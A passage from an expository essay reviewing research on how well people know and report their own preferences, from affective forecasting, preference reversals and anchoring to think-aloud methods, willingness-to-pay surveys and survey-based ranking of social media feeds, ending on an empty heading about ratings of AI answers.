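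Daniel Gilbert and Nisbett's collaborator Timothy Wilson did much of the early research. In a 1998 study, they and their colleagues asked assistant professors at the University of Texas to imagine being granted or denied tenure, a permanent post. The professors expected the decision to make a large difference to their happiness over the next five years. But among former assistant professors who had received a decision within the past five years, those denied tenure weren't reliably less happy than those granted it.

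The forecasts came from one group of professors and the reports of happiness from another, so the study couldn't show whether any particular professor was wrong. The professors who were turned down may also have differed from those still waiting for a decision. But those still waiting would have had to differ a great deal from their predecessors for their forecasts to be right.

Gilbert and Wilson proposed two main explanations. People underestimate how well they will come to terms with a disappointment, for example by deciding that they never liked the department anyway. They also picture the event by itself and forget what else will be going on. A professor who imagines losing his job thinks only about the loss, but two years later he will spend most of the day thinking about his work, his children or the traffic.

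A simple calculation shows how much this can matter. If a person spends a share $p$ of her time thinking about an event, her average happiness is

$$\text{average} = p \times \text{happiness when thinking about it} + (1-p) \times \text{happiness otherwise}$$

Suppose a voter's candidate wins an election, and over the next month she rates her happiness at 9 out of 10 when she thinks about the victory and 6 when she doesn't. If she thinks about it a tenth of the time, her average for the month is 6.3. A forecast of 9 would be accurate for the times when she is thinking about the victory but far too high for the month.

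In 2012 Linda Levine and her colleagues argued that much of the apparent error came from this sort of mismatch between questions. Researchers typically ask people how happy they will be in general if an event happens, but many take this to mean how happy they will be about the event. Later, the researchers ask the same people how happy they are, without mentioning the event. Our voter would answer 9 and then 6.3, so she would appear to be wrong by 2.7 points even if she had correctly predicted her feelings about the election.

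Levine and her colleagues tested how well people predict their emotional reactions to an election and an exam grade. Participants accurately predicted the strength of their feelings when they were asked, both before and after, about the event itself. They overestimated it when the questions were about their feelings in general, and explaining the question more clearly reduced the error.

Wilson and Gilbert replied in 2013 that the impact bias was "alive and well" and that Levine and her colleagues had overlooked much of the evidence for it. A later paper, *Transformative Experiences, Cognitive Modelling and Affective Forecasting*, includes its own meta-analysis and still describes the bias as debated.

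The two sides may disagree more about which question matters than about people. Levine's results suggest that our voter knows how she will feel when she thinks about the election. But if she imagines only those moments when asked about the whole month, she may also imagine only those moments when she decides how much of her savings to give to the campaign. Clearer wording would make her forecast look more accurate but might not change how she decides. The objection is stronger against studies that use the size of the error to measure how little people know about their emotions.

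More recent findings are more mixed than the early ones. *Discrete and dimensional approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) points out that in some studies people underestimated their future feelings, and in others they predicted them accurately. It also notes that 66% of the articles in two meta-analyses focused on inaccuracy, with words such as "error", "bias" or "failure" in their titles. Researchers looking for mistakes may choose events that produce them, as Nisbett and Wilson did.

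*Using emotion to guide decisions* (2023) examined important decisions, including how medical students ranked training programmes, which colleges people applied to, and whether people travelled as Covid-19 declined. People said they relied more on how intense their emotions would be than on how often they would feel them or how long they would last. They also forecast intensity more accurately than frequency or duration. This is consistent with the older finding that people misjudge intensity, since they could misjudge duration even more.

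Medical students who had forecast the intensity of their feelings more accurately were more satisfied with their programmes several months later. They may have chosen better. It may also be that, because students generally expect to be pleased with a programme they rank highly, those who ended up satisfied would tend to have the more accurate forecasts. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know how satisfied the same students would have been with the programmes they ranked lower.

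### What people want in a partner

In 2008 Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel published a study in which 163 Northwestern University students described their ideal partner and then went on a series of four-minute speed dates. In their descriptions, men gave more importance to looks than women did, and women gave more importance to earning prospects than men did. But on the dates, these qualities were related to romantic interest in much the same way for both sexes. A student's stated ideals also did not predict which qualities attracted that student. Citing Nisbett and Wilson, Eastwick and Finkel suggested that people may lack introspective awareness of what attracts them.

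The students might have known what they wanted in a long-term partner but had little opportunity to act on it. Four minutes is long enough to see what someone looks like but too short to learn whether they are loyal. If everyone is a student at the same university, earning prospects may also vary too little to affect their choices much.

Research on couples had seemed to show that ideals matter more. Researchers asked people how much they wanted each of many traits and how much of each their partner had, then correlated the two sets of ratings to measure how well the partner matched the ideal. This measure correlated with relationship satisfaction, typically at .20 to .40. But nearly everyone wants a kind partner, so a woman who has one will seem to have found her ideal, and will probably be happy, even if her particular tastes don't affect her happiness.

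An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Anna's column gives her ideals and Tom's gives his traits, both on a scale from 1 to 10. The other two columns give the averages for everyone in the study.

| Trait | Average ideal | Anna's ideal | Average partner | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kind | 9 | 9 | 8 | 8 |
| Funny | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Ambitious | 6 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Religious | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

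Anna's ideals correlate .80 with Tom's traits, so he looks like an excellent match. Researchers can correct for shared tastes by subtracting the average rating for each trait before calculating the correlation. Anna's ideals then become 0, −1, 1 and 0, because she cares less than most people about humour and more about ambition. Tom's traits become 0, 1, −1 and 0, because he is funnier and less ambitious than most partners. The correlation is now −1. Tom has the qualities most people want, but he differs from the average partner in the opposite way to how Anna's ideals differ from the average. If she is happy with him, researchers using the uncorrected correlation would wrongly take this as evidence that people's individual ideals predict whom they like.

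Eastwick, Sparks and colleagues (2024), in *A Worldwide Test of the Predictive Validity of Ideal Partner Preference Matching*, made this correction with 10,358 people in 43 countries, both single and in relationships, whom they asked about 35 traits. People evaluated partners more positively when the partners matched their ideals. The coefficient was .19, which means that people whose match was one standard deviation better than average tended to evaluate the partner about a fifth of a standard deviation more favourably. It fell to .11 when the researchers also accounted for how well the partner matched the ideals that people generally share.

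To study one trait at a time, researchers test whether it matters more to people who say they want it:

$$\text{attraction} = a + b_1 \times \text{ideal} + b_2 \times \text{trait} + b_3 \times (\text{ideal} \times \text{trait})$$

If funny people are attractive to everyone, $b_2$ will be large. Only $b_3$ shows whether they are especially attractive to people who say they want a funny partner. Eastwick and colleagues found that $b_3$ averaged .04 across traits. Suppose that, for the average person, a one-unit increase in how funny a partner is raises attraction by .30 units. It would then raise attraction by .34 for someone whose stated desire for humour is one standard deviation above average, and by .26 for someone one standard deviation below. Small effects like this can add up over 35 traits, which may be why the overall match predicts attraction better than any one trait does.

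A correlation between ideals and a current partner's traits could also arise if people revise their ideals to fit the partner they have. Eastwick and colleagues looked separately at people who had stated their ideals before their relationship began and found effects of a similar size, so revised ideals are unlikely to explain the whole result. Wishful perception is still possible, because participants in this kind of research usually rate their partners' traits themselves. A man who wants an intelligent partner may come to see the woman he falls in love with as intelligent.

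The researchers also compared how much people said traits mattered with how strongly those traits predicted their evaluations. Both men and women underestimated the importance of attractiveness, and women did so more. Women overestimated the importance of earning potential, while men underestimated it. But some of the apparent importance of attractiveness could be a halo effect, like the one with the Belgian teacher. If liking a partner makes people find the partner better looking, attractiveness will predict their evaluations partly for that reason, and their claim that looks mattered less could be more accurate than it seems.

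### Knowing the order but not the distance

People do best in this research when they only have to rank things or say whether something will feel good or bad. They are much better at predicting which of several groups or foods they will react to most favourably than at predicting how their reactions will compare with other people's. They can usually tell that a promotion will please them, but not how much or for how long. Their stated romantic ideals predict attraction less reliably, because these mostly describe what nearly everyone likes and add only a little about what will attract them in particular.

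How much an error matters depends on the decision. Suppose a woman expects to rate her happiness at 9 in one job and 6 in another, but would actually rate it at 7 and 6. She will still choose the job that makes her happier, despite exaggerating the difference threefold. But the error could lead her to give up more salary for that job than one extra point of happiness is worth to her.

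## Does asking people about a preference change it?

Sometimes people have no settled preference until somebody asks. The woman who misjudged how happy two jobs would make her did prefer one of them, but our shopper may have no preference between the navy and brown jackets until a friend asks. The way the friend asks may then determine which jacket she comes to prefer. Psychologists call the result a constructed preference. Her answer isn't a mistake about herself, because she had no earlier preference to be wrong about.

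### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Some of the earliest evidence came from gambling. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, offered people pairs of bets such as these:

- a safe bet, with a 99% chance of winning 4 dollars and a 1% chance of losing 1 dollar
- a long shot, with a 33% chance of winning 16 dollars and a 67% chance of losing 2 dollars

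On average, the two bets pay almost exactly the same:

$$0.99 \times 4 - 0.01 \times 1 = 3.95 \qquad\qquad 0.33 \times 16 - 0.67 \times 2 = 3.94$$

The 173 male students saw pairs of bets, each with a safe bet and a long shot, and chose the one they would rather play. About an hour later, they looked at the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell the right to play each one. All the money was imaginary. A student who prefers the safe bet should ask more for it, but 127 of the students priced the long shot higher in every pair where they had chosen the safe bet. They had felt as strongly about these choices as about the ones that matched their later prices.

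To check whether carelessness could explain this, Lichtenstein and Slovic supposed that each student truly preferred one bet in a pair but sometimes gave the wrong answer by accident, equally often whichever bet he preferred. If $p$ is the share of cases in which students truly preferred the safe bet, then

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad-bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

Here $a$ is the share of cases in which both answers favoured the safe bet (8.5%), and $d$ is the share in which both favoured the long shot (45.9%). In the remaining cases, students chose the safe bet but priced the long shot higher ($b$, 42.5%), or did the reverse ($c$, 3.1%). These figures put $p(1-p)$ at about .29, but it can never exceed .25, so no value of $p$ fits. The closest is $p = .5$, at which accidents should produce both kinds of contradiction equally often, but the first kind was about 14 times as common as the second.

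Another 14 men played for real money. They answered every question three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before the last round. Eleven still contradicted themselves in the same direction, and six of those did so every time they had chosen the safe bet.

In an interview transcript that Lichtenstein and Slovic released, one man had chosen a near-certain 400 points over a smaller chance of 1,600 all three times. But his final prices were 400 points for the safe bet and 550 for the long shot. Someone could sell him the long shot for 550, let him swap it for the safe bet he prefers, and buy the safe bet back for 400. He would lose 150 points each time without playing either bet. The experimenter interviewed 11 men. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three did so only after hearing about this trap, and two insisted that their answers reflected how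 they really felt.

Lichtenstein and Slovic think people set a price by starting from the prize and adjusting downwards. The safe bet's $4 prize hardly needs adjusting, but the long shot's $16 prize has to come down by about $12, and people stop too soon. When they choose between the bets, they can compare them directly, and the chance of winning or losing counts for more. Some of the men noticed the difference. One explained that his view of the long shot had changed when he priced it because it "wasn't being compared with something".

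Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* found the same pattern among patrons of a Las Vegas casino, so it is not limited to students.

A person's preferences can reverse even if some of what underlies them is stable. Mellers, Ordonez and Birnbaum (1992) point out that prices and choices should rank bets in the same order only if people combine values and probabilities by the same rule in both tasks. Someone could value money and judge the odds the same way in both tasks, but combine the two differently when choosing than when setting a price, and so have no single ranking of the bets to report.

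### Prices from a social security number

The price people are willing to pay for a product can also depend on an unrelated number. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and computer accessories. They asked the students whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, and then asked for the most they would pay. The students had a real chance of having to buy something, under rules that made it best to answer honestly.

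| Average maximum price, in dollars | Lowest fifth of social security numbers | Highest fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | 8.64 | 26.18 |
| Cordless keyboard | 16.09 | 55.64 |
| Average wine | 8.64 | 27.91 |
| Rare wine | 11.73 | 37.55 |

Students with the highest numbers typically offered about three times as much as those with the lowest. Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above the trackball and the rare wine above the average one. Someone who compared prices between students could easily rank the wines in the wrong order, because students with high numbers offered more for the average wine than those with low numbers offered for the rare one.

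Ariely and colleagues explain this by proposing that people have a range of acceptable prices. Suppose that a woman would find anything from 5 to 30 dollars reasonable for the average wine and 10 to 50 for the rare one, and that her number ends in 25. Her range doesn't settle whether she should pay 25 dollars for the average wine. If she happens to say yes, she has to value the rare wine at more than 25, and her later answers will seem to reflect a settled preference.

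To test whether the students were just unsure what such things cost, the researchers used an unpleasant high-pitched sound, which has no market price, and let people hear it before they named the payment they would want for listening again. In one experiment, 90 students first considered an amount formed from three digits of their social security number. Those with low numbers then asked for an average of $3.55, and those with high numbers asked for an average of $5.76. The students also ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or buying spoiled milk, and the number had no detectable effect on this ranking. They seem to have known how annoying the sound was compared with other annoyances, but not how much money they should want for enduring it.

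First answers also had a lasting effect. Another 44 students heard three different sounds, and before pricing each one they considered a payment of 10, 50 or 90 cents. One group saw these amounts in rising order and the other in falling order. By the third sound, both groups had seen all three amounts. The rising group had just seen 90 cents but still asked for less, 45 cents on average against 63. People who accept a swapped face as their choice, and later prefer it, may also be staying consistent with an earlier answer.

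Later researchers found much smaller effects. In 2012, Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis tried the same method and found that the arbitrary number had only a very weak influence with common goods. They found no influence with lotteries. In 2014, Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated one of the experiments with annoying sounds and found an effect that was much smaller than the original and not statistically reliable.

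The original figures were imprecise because each fifth of the business students contained only 11 people. The correlation between social security number and price was .52 for the keyboard (95% interval about .29 to .69) and .33 for the average wine (about .07 to .55). An arbitrary number may slightly change what people will pay, but these experiments are weak evidence that it would triple the price.

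### Giving reasons for liking a jam

A question can also change a preference by making people think about it in an unusual way. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 students taste and rate five strawberry jams that experts had already rated. Before rating them, half wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, and the other half explained their choice of university major. The students' ratings correlated .55 with the experts' among those who had written about their majors, and .11 among those who had analysed the jams.

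In a second study, 243 students chose university courses. Those who analysed their reasons made choices that agreed less with expert opinion, measured by other students' evaluations of the courses. So did those who evaluated every feature of every course, apparently because they came to see the courses as more alike.

Newell and Shanks criticize the jam study in *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, an extract from their book *Open Minded* in The MIT Press Reader. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their reactions to any, so they may have mixed up or forgotten the tastes. In an early version of the study, five people gave their reasons straight after each jam and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few for a firm conclusion. The students who gave reasons also rated the jams in line with those reasons, possibly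 because they thought the experimenters would check for consistency.

A student who likes the jam that experts rate lowest isn't making an error, and she should buy it. Agreement with the experts would also have fallen if giving reasons had merely made the ratings more random, without moving anyone's taste in a particular direction.

In the 1993 paper that the Monet example comes from, Wilson and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by asking people later whether they were happy with their choice. They showed 43 female students two art posters, a Monet and a Van Gogh, and three humorous ones, such as one of a cat on a rope. Half the women wrote why they liked or disliked each poster, and the experimenter threw these answers away. The women then rated the posters, and each picked one to take home while nobody was watching.

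Of the women who had not analysed their reasons, 20 of 21 took an art poster, compared with 14 of the 22 who had. About three and a half weeks later, a different experimenter telephoned and asked whether they had hung the poster up, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The women who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied by about half a standard deviation, although when they chose, they had liked their posters at least as much as the other women liked theirs.

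The proposed explanation is that some reactions are easier to put into words than others. It is easier to say what is funny about a poster of a cat on a rope than what is appealing about a Monet. The women gave about twice as many reasons for liking each humorous poster as for disliking it (1.95 against 0.92), but the numbers were closer for the art (1.59 against 1.20). They then changed their attitudes to fit what they had written, and the attitude their reasons implied correlated .93 with their ratings. At home they no longer analysed the poster each time they saw it. Wilson and colleagues think that the women then went back to judging pictures as they usually did, and were again indifferent to the cat poster.

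This account explains the women's choices better than it explains their later dissatisfaction. If they were dissatisfied because they regretted a temporary liking for humorous posters, those who gave reasons but still took an art poster should have been as satisfied as those who took one without giving reasons. They were less satisfied, and the gap was nearly two thirds as large as the overall gap between women who gave reasons and women who didn't. Some of them may have switched between the Monet and the Van Gogh, or the difference may be due to chance, since only 14 women gave reasons and took an art poster.

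Nalini Ambady found a similar effect when people judged others. Participants who had to explain their ratings of teachers were much less accurate than those who rated them immediately, after a delay or after a distraction. This supports the idea that explaining can disrupt a judgement, but the study differs from the jam and poster studies because the teachers' effectiveness wasn't a matter of the participants' own taste.

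The effect has limits. Women who had taken more art courses hardly changed their ratings after giving reasons, although the study was too small to firmly establish this difference. Wilson and colleagues suggest that knowledgeable people have more consistent beliefs, so whichever reasons come to mind will probably support the same attitude. They also expect little change with something like a can opener, because people can easily say what makes a good one. They cite evidence that people who attend to their feelings without trying to explain them do not change their attitudes in this way.

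### Practice and familiar goods

Many economists think that experiments like these test people before they have had a chance to learn what they want. Charles Plott called this the discovered preference hypothesis. In his view, people facing an unfamiliar task answer impulsively, but with practice and real consequences their choices come to reflect stable preferences.

In 1979 Plott and David Grether repeated the gambling experiments with real incentives, hoping to discredit the psychologists' conclusions, but the reversals persisted. In 1990, however, Yun-Peng Chu and Ruey-Ling Chu traded against people who reversed their preferences, making them lose money, and the reversals soon became rare. In 1996 James Cox and Grether found that after several rounds of an auction, people's prices generally agreed with their choices.

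Ordinary decisions provide some support too. The weights that Cash and Oppenheimer's participants stated for features of homes still predicted their choices well a day or two later. In the experiments that The MIT Press Reader describes, most people chose the imaginary car that their own ratings of each feature's importance predicted, whether they chose immediately, after deliberating, or after a distraction. They could do this without knowing in advance which car they wanted, as long as they had fairly stable opinions about things like fuel economy.

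Practice can make people consistent without helping them discover anything, however. Ariely and colleagues had 53 students bid against one another in small groups for the chance to be paid to hear an annoying sound. Some groups had first considered a payment of 10 cents and others a payment of 1 dollar. Over nine rounds, bids became more alike within each group, but the 10-cent and 1-dollar groups did not converge. Winners received an average of 8 cents per sound in the 10-cent groups and 59 cents in the 1-dollar groups. Group members were copying one another, though someone who saw only one group might have thought they were discovering what the sound was worth to them.

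The sounds were a favourable case for this argument because the students had never priced such a thing before. Someone who buys coffee every morning has drunk what she chose hundreds of times, so she would probably have noticed if she disliked it. Most people choose a career or a house only a few times, so we can infer much less from repeated choices about whether they know what they want in either.

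### Was there a preference to report?

Ariely and colleagues wrote that their business students "did not have, or were unable to retrieve" personal values for the products. Wilson and Dunn, in *Self-Knowledge*, emphasize the second problem, that introspection can't reach much of what goes on in the mind, including the processes behind attitudes. A better question might help a person report a preference she already has, but if she has none yet, it can only help her form one.

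Asking the same question twice won't separate the two. The man in the transcript chose the safe bet all three times, yet he priced the long shot higher all three times. His answers to each question were stable, but they contradicted his answers to the other. People may also repeat an answer because they remember giving it.

A better test randomly assigns people different versions of the question, so that nobody has an earlier answer to match. In the first gambling experiment, students chose the safe bet 51% of the time but priced it higher only 12% of the time. If separate groups had given those answers, at least 39% of the preferences would have had to depend on the question. The other 61% might be settled, or another question might change them too.

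Even then, researchers have to check that the question changed what people wanted and not just how they expressed it. The students who heard the annoying sound gave different prices but similar rankings, so their dislike of it may have been settled all along. One way to check is to give people more help, such as letting them taste the jams again as they answer. If people who were first asked different questions now move towards the same answers, they probably already had preferences but reported them badly. If each group becomes surer of its own answers, the questions probably formed their preferences.

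Researchers can also wait and measure the preference again. If somebody had a preference before being asked about it, that preference should tend to return once the question's influence fades, as Wilson and colleagues believe happened with the posters. But a preference can also return without having existed before the question. A woman may have no opinion of a poster until she looks at it, and then form the same opinion each time because the same things appeal to her. Her taste is stable even though she has no stored preference, and a friend who wants to buy her a picture needs to know only her taste.

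## How should users be asked what they want?

A company deciding which jacket to make or which video to show next has to ask people what they want, even if the question partly shapes their answers. Companies commonly ask which option people like, why they chose it, how much each feature matters, and whether they would buy or use the product. People can answer some of these questions much better than others.

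### Which do you like?

If a shopper says she prefers the green jacket to the brown one, the store can usually believe her. But her answer covers only those two jackets and how she feels about them now. Asking which of two things she prefers is also safer than asking how much she likes each, because people know the order of their preferences better than how strong they are.

Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, describe a related problem from a workshop with experts from seven large online platforms. Several of them had found it hard to get any answer except 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. YouTube has tried a scale with one unfavourable option and four favourable ones, ending in "absolutely outstanding". People also answer "Does this post make you angry?" differently from "Do you think this post would make people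 angry?" They can answer the first by noticing their own reaction, but for the second they have to judge how other people would react.

People may also like something without coming back for more of it. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared three questions on a large social media platform. Right after a video, they asked some users how well it matched their interests, others whether it was worth their time, and others how likely they were to return for more posts like it. They collected at least 58,000 answers to each question and used them to predict who would watch videos again the next day.

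Their model was right 78% of the time without any survey answers. Adding answers about interest or time well spent made no reliable difference, but adding answers about returning raised its accuracy to 83%. A company that wants to know what people will do should therefore ask them directly. But people may expect to return to videos they would rather give up, so the question that best predicts their behaviour may not best reveal what they want.

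### Why did you choose it?

A shopper's explanation of her choice can suggest what to test by experiment, such as a thinner lining, but it can't establish what caused the choice.

People who test websites and apps also often ask users to think aloud as they work. In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) argued that people can report the thoughts they are attending to, because these are in short-term memory, the small store of information a person is currently using. Saying these thoughts aloud should hardly affect them, although putting an image into words takes longer. Asking for explanations is riskier, because people may have to attend to things they would otherwise have ignored, which can change how they do the task.

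Ericsson and Simon argued that the inaccurate reports in earlier research arose because participants were asked about things they had never attended to and so had to infer an answer. Nisbett and Wilson also thought their participants were inferring. The two pairs disagreed about the remedy, since Ericsson and Simon expected accurate reports from people who were asked only for the thoughts they had in mind.

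When a woman testing an online shop says, "I'm looking for the basket," that is good evidence of what she is trying to do. If the researcher asks why she couldn't find it and she says the icon was too pale, she is offering a theory about the cause. Specific answers are also more convincing than general ones. Someone who merely agrees that she solved a problem in steps may be guessing, but if she names the steps and they fit the rest of what she did, she probably remembers them.

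Thinking aloud can still change what people do. In *The validity of verbal protocols*, Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) gave 24 students four kinds of problem. Each student thought aloud while solving one kind, solved another silently, and solved the other two silently but reported their thoughts right after each problem. The table compares thinking aloud with working silently.

| Task | Change in accuracy | Extra time |
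|---|---|---|
| Adding three three-digit numbers | 14 points lower | 7% |
| Solving anagrams | no reliable change | 44% |
| Finding the bet with the higher average payoff | 20 points higher | 22% |
| Completing visual patterns | no reliable change | 7% |

The theory correctly implied that thinking aloud might impair addition, because people have to hold so many numbers in memory. It also implied that thinking aloud should not affect choices between bets, yet these changed the most. Russo and colleagues suggest that students may have worked harder on the bets because someone was listening. A shopper who thinks aloud in front of a researcher may likewise compare prices more carefully than she would at home. Only six students thought aloud on each task, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain. Testers can check for such changes by having a second group use the product in silence.

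Reports given straight afterwards had other problems. Students who saw only their answer as a reminder reported 25% to 74% fewer thoughts than students who had thought aloud, depending on the task. When students saw the addition problem again, they reported more thoughts than those who had thought aloud, an average of 13.3 against 10.1. They probably worked out some of these from the problem instead of remembering them, though the students who thought aloud may also have left some thoughts out.

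### How much does each feature matter?

Researchers can ask people directly to rate each feature or divide points among them. Or they can use conjoint analysis, as Cash and Oppenheimer did, and infer the weights from choices. In the most common version, each person repeatedly chooses one of several products or none of them. If price is one of the features, researchers can also estimate the most that she would pay, which is the highest price that satisfies

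$$\text{value of the features} + \text{value of the price} \ge \text{value of buying nothing}$$

Suppose a shopper values a jacket's features at 6 points and buying nothing at 2. If a price of 80 dollars takes away 3 points, 100 dollars takes away 4 and 120 dollars takes away 5, she would pay up to 100 dollars.

The evidence doesn't clearly favour conjoint analysis over direct questioning, although many marketing researchers expect it to be more accurate because choosing between products resembles shopping. In Cash and Oppenheimer's study of homes, the weights people stated predicted their choices a day or two later almost as well as the weights fitted to their earlier choices. In *Adaptive Self-Explication of Multi-attribute Preferences*, Srinivasan and Netzer (2007) developed a direct method that adapts its questions to each person's earlier answers. In a study of digital cameras with 12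 features, it was 35% to 52% better at predicting people's top choices than the methods they compared it with. These included two alternatives to direct questioning, one of them an adaptive form of conjoint analysis. They also included the traditional way of asking directly, so the result supports asking careful questions more than it supports asking directly.

Few of these comparisons involve real purchases. In *CBC vs. ACBC*, Chapman, Alford and colleagues at Microsoft had the same people complete two kinds of conjoint survey about computer accessories. The adaptive survey's estimates of how many people would prefer one product to another closely matched actual market data. This is better evidence than one survey predicting another, but market data show only totals, and estimated totals can be right even when there are large errors about individual buyers, if those errors cancel out.

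A company can use either method to learn roughly which listed features matter most for products like those in the survey, but not to learn the effect of a feature that nobody listed, such as where the jacket hangs in the shop.

### Would you buy it?

Researchers measure how much people overstate what they would pay by comparing hypothetical answers with answers that can cost them money. One way to get honest answers is to ask each person for the most she would pay and then draw a price at random. If the drawn price is no higher than her answer, she has to buy at the drawn price. Otherwise she can't buy.

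Suppose a jacket is worth 80 dollars to her. Her best answer is 80. If she says 100 and the draw is 90, she overpays by 10 dollars. If she says 60 and the draw is 70, she misses a jacket she would gladly have bought for 70.

Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, combined 77 studies and found that hypothetical willingness to pay averaged 21% more than real willingness to pay. Indirect methods, such as conjoint analysis, overstated it more than direct questions did. Their model predicts overstatements of 9% with direct questions and 19% with indirect methods for everyday goods, and 28% and 40% for specialty goods, which people choose more carefully. Indirect methods may overstate more because people who make many choices in a row stay consistent with a largely arbitrary first choice, as they did in Ariely and colleagues' experiments.

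The average varies greatly with the studies included. *The criterion validity of willingness to pay methods*, a review of 159 comparisons, found that hypothetical amounts averaged 3.2 times the real ones. Schmidt and Bijmolt's average covers only private goods and services, and leaves out two extreme results in which the amounts differed eightfold or ninefold. A company therefore can't rely on a standard discount to turn answers into a sales forecast. It can use the answers to compare two similar products if people exaggerate about equally for both, but that would be a poor assumption for products as different as a bar of soap and a racing bicycle.

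### Why not just watch what people do?

Observing behaviour avoids some of these problems, but behaviour also reflects habit, impulse and how a company presents the options. According to an internal Meta document that Cunningham and colleagues cite, 0.72% of users hid like counts on posts when they had to turn this setting on. When it was on by default, 35% left it on. The two figures would lead to very different estimates of how many people want to see likes.

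Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might conclude that the guest wants more, when he is hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In their model, every user has a reflective side and an impulsive side, and what the reflective side wants counts as the user's real preference. After each item, there is a probability $q$ that she still wants another. Once she has had enough, there is a probability $p$ that each item draws her into the next one anyway. If an item she wants is worth $v$ on average, and the time it takes would be worth $W$ elsewhere, then

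$$\text{items viewed} = \frac{1}{1-q} + \frac{p}{1-p}$$

$$\text{net benefit} = \frac{v-W}{1-q} - \frac{pW}{1-p}$$

The first term in each formula covers the items she wanted, and the second covers those she viewed after she had had enough. Let $v$ be 3 and $W$ be 1.

| | Wanted items | Unwanted items | Total | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original feed ($q = 0.8$, $p = 0$) | 5 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
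| Holds her interest longer ($q = 0.89$, $p = 0$) | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |
| Harder to stop ($q = 0.8$, $p = 0.8$) | 5 | 4 | 9 | 6 |

Both changes lengthen her visits from 5 items to 9, so a platform that measures only visit length can't tell them apart. If the feed becomes even harder to stop, her visits keep getting longer until $p$ rises above about 0.91, when the net benefit turns negative and she quits.

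This is a model, not a measurement of real users, and people may not always side with their reflective selves. But it can guide what platforms ask users. Kleinberg and colleagues propose asking how satisfied people are after visits of different lengths, or comparing how long they wanted to stay with how long they stayed. In the last row of the table, the user would say she had wanted to view 5 items, and the platform would have recorded that she viewed 9.

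Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared what Twitter's ranking algorithm selected with what users said they wanted. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. They shuffled the tweets together and asked users whether they wanted to see more like each one.

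Users slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less than those in the other set, by 0.18 standard deviations. The algorithm's tweets also expressed more anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm, so time spent was a particularly poor guide to which political tweets people said they wanted.

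Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed from the ten tweets each user had rated highest. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but hostility fell almost entirely because there were fewer attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. The simulated feed also contained fewer tweets from political opponents. Giving people what they say they want may therefore narrow what they see. The researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and nobody used the simulated feed, so the study can't show whether people would have been happier with it.

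In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 social media users aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. The users blamed the algorithm for putting engagement ahead of quality. They may be right, but their explanation of their own behavior leaves out whatever made them click. When they arranged a feed for an imaginary person, they chose more reliable posts and rated the result as more satisfying than a feed designed to maximize engagement. But people may choose more virtuously for someone else, so this doesn't show what they would open themselves.

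### Ranking a feed by survey

Five of the seven platforms at the workshop were already surveying users about individual posts. They can ask about only a tiny share of the posts people see, so they train models to predict users' answers about the rest. One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically had a correlation of about .2 with users' real answers. A feed that ranks posts by users' stated preferences therefore relies mostly on rough predictions of their survey answers.

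Survey answers can improve predictions of what interests users. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a survey in which randomly chosen users rate how well a short video matches their interests. When Facebook's earlier rules classified a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. A model trained on the survey answers raised this to 63.2%. In a test with more than 10 million users, ranking with the new model increased high ratings by 5.4%, reduced low ratings by 6.84% and increased engagement by 5.2%.

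The ratings were likely to improve somewhat, since Meta had trained the model to predict them. The rise in engagement shows that a platform can ask people what they want without losing their attention, but it can't show that they benefited, for the reason Kleinberg and colleagues give.

Complaints provide a separate check. In a 14-day experiment, Bakhshi and colleagues ranked videos partly by whether users would say they were likely to return for more. Visits per user rose by only 0.03%, but users marked videos "not interested" 2.6% less often and reported fewer of them. This suggests the ranking removed some videos people didn't want, although two weeks is too short to show whether they were glad of the change in the long run.

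### Five practices

- Randomize the order of the options. With a fixed order, one of several equally good products could look the most popular, like the right-hand stockings.
- Find causes by experiment. Changing the default for hiding likes revealed an influence that a survey about likes could easily have missed.
- Ask soon after the choice, and show people what they chose. White's participants reported what had influenced them less accurately after a week, and Russo and colleagues' students forgot many of their thoughts within moments. A reminder can also help people invent an answer, so it is safer to use one when asking what they like than when asking how they decided.
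- Name the features. Morris and colleagues asked about each feature of a home by name, and people's answers agreed closely with their choices. It is worth including a feature that made no difference, like the power saw in Nisbett and Wilson's film study, to see how many people say it did.
- Ask again later. An answer given at the moment of choice may not last, as the poster study suggested. Behaviour can change direction too. When Facebook removed some of its quality controls for a random group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years.

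## What do people's ratings of AI answers record?

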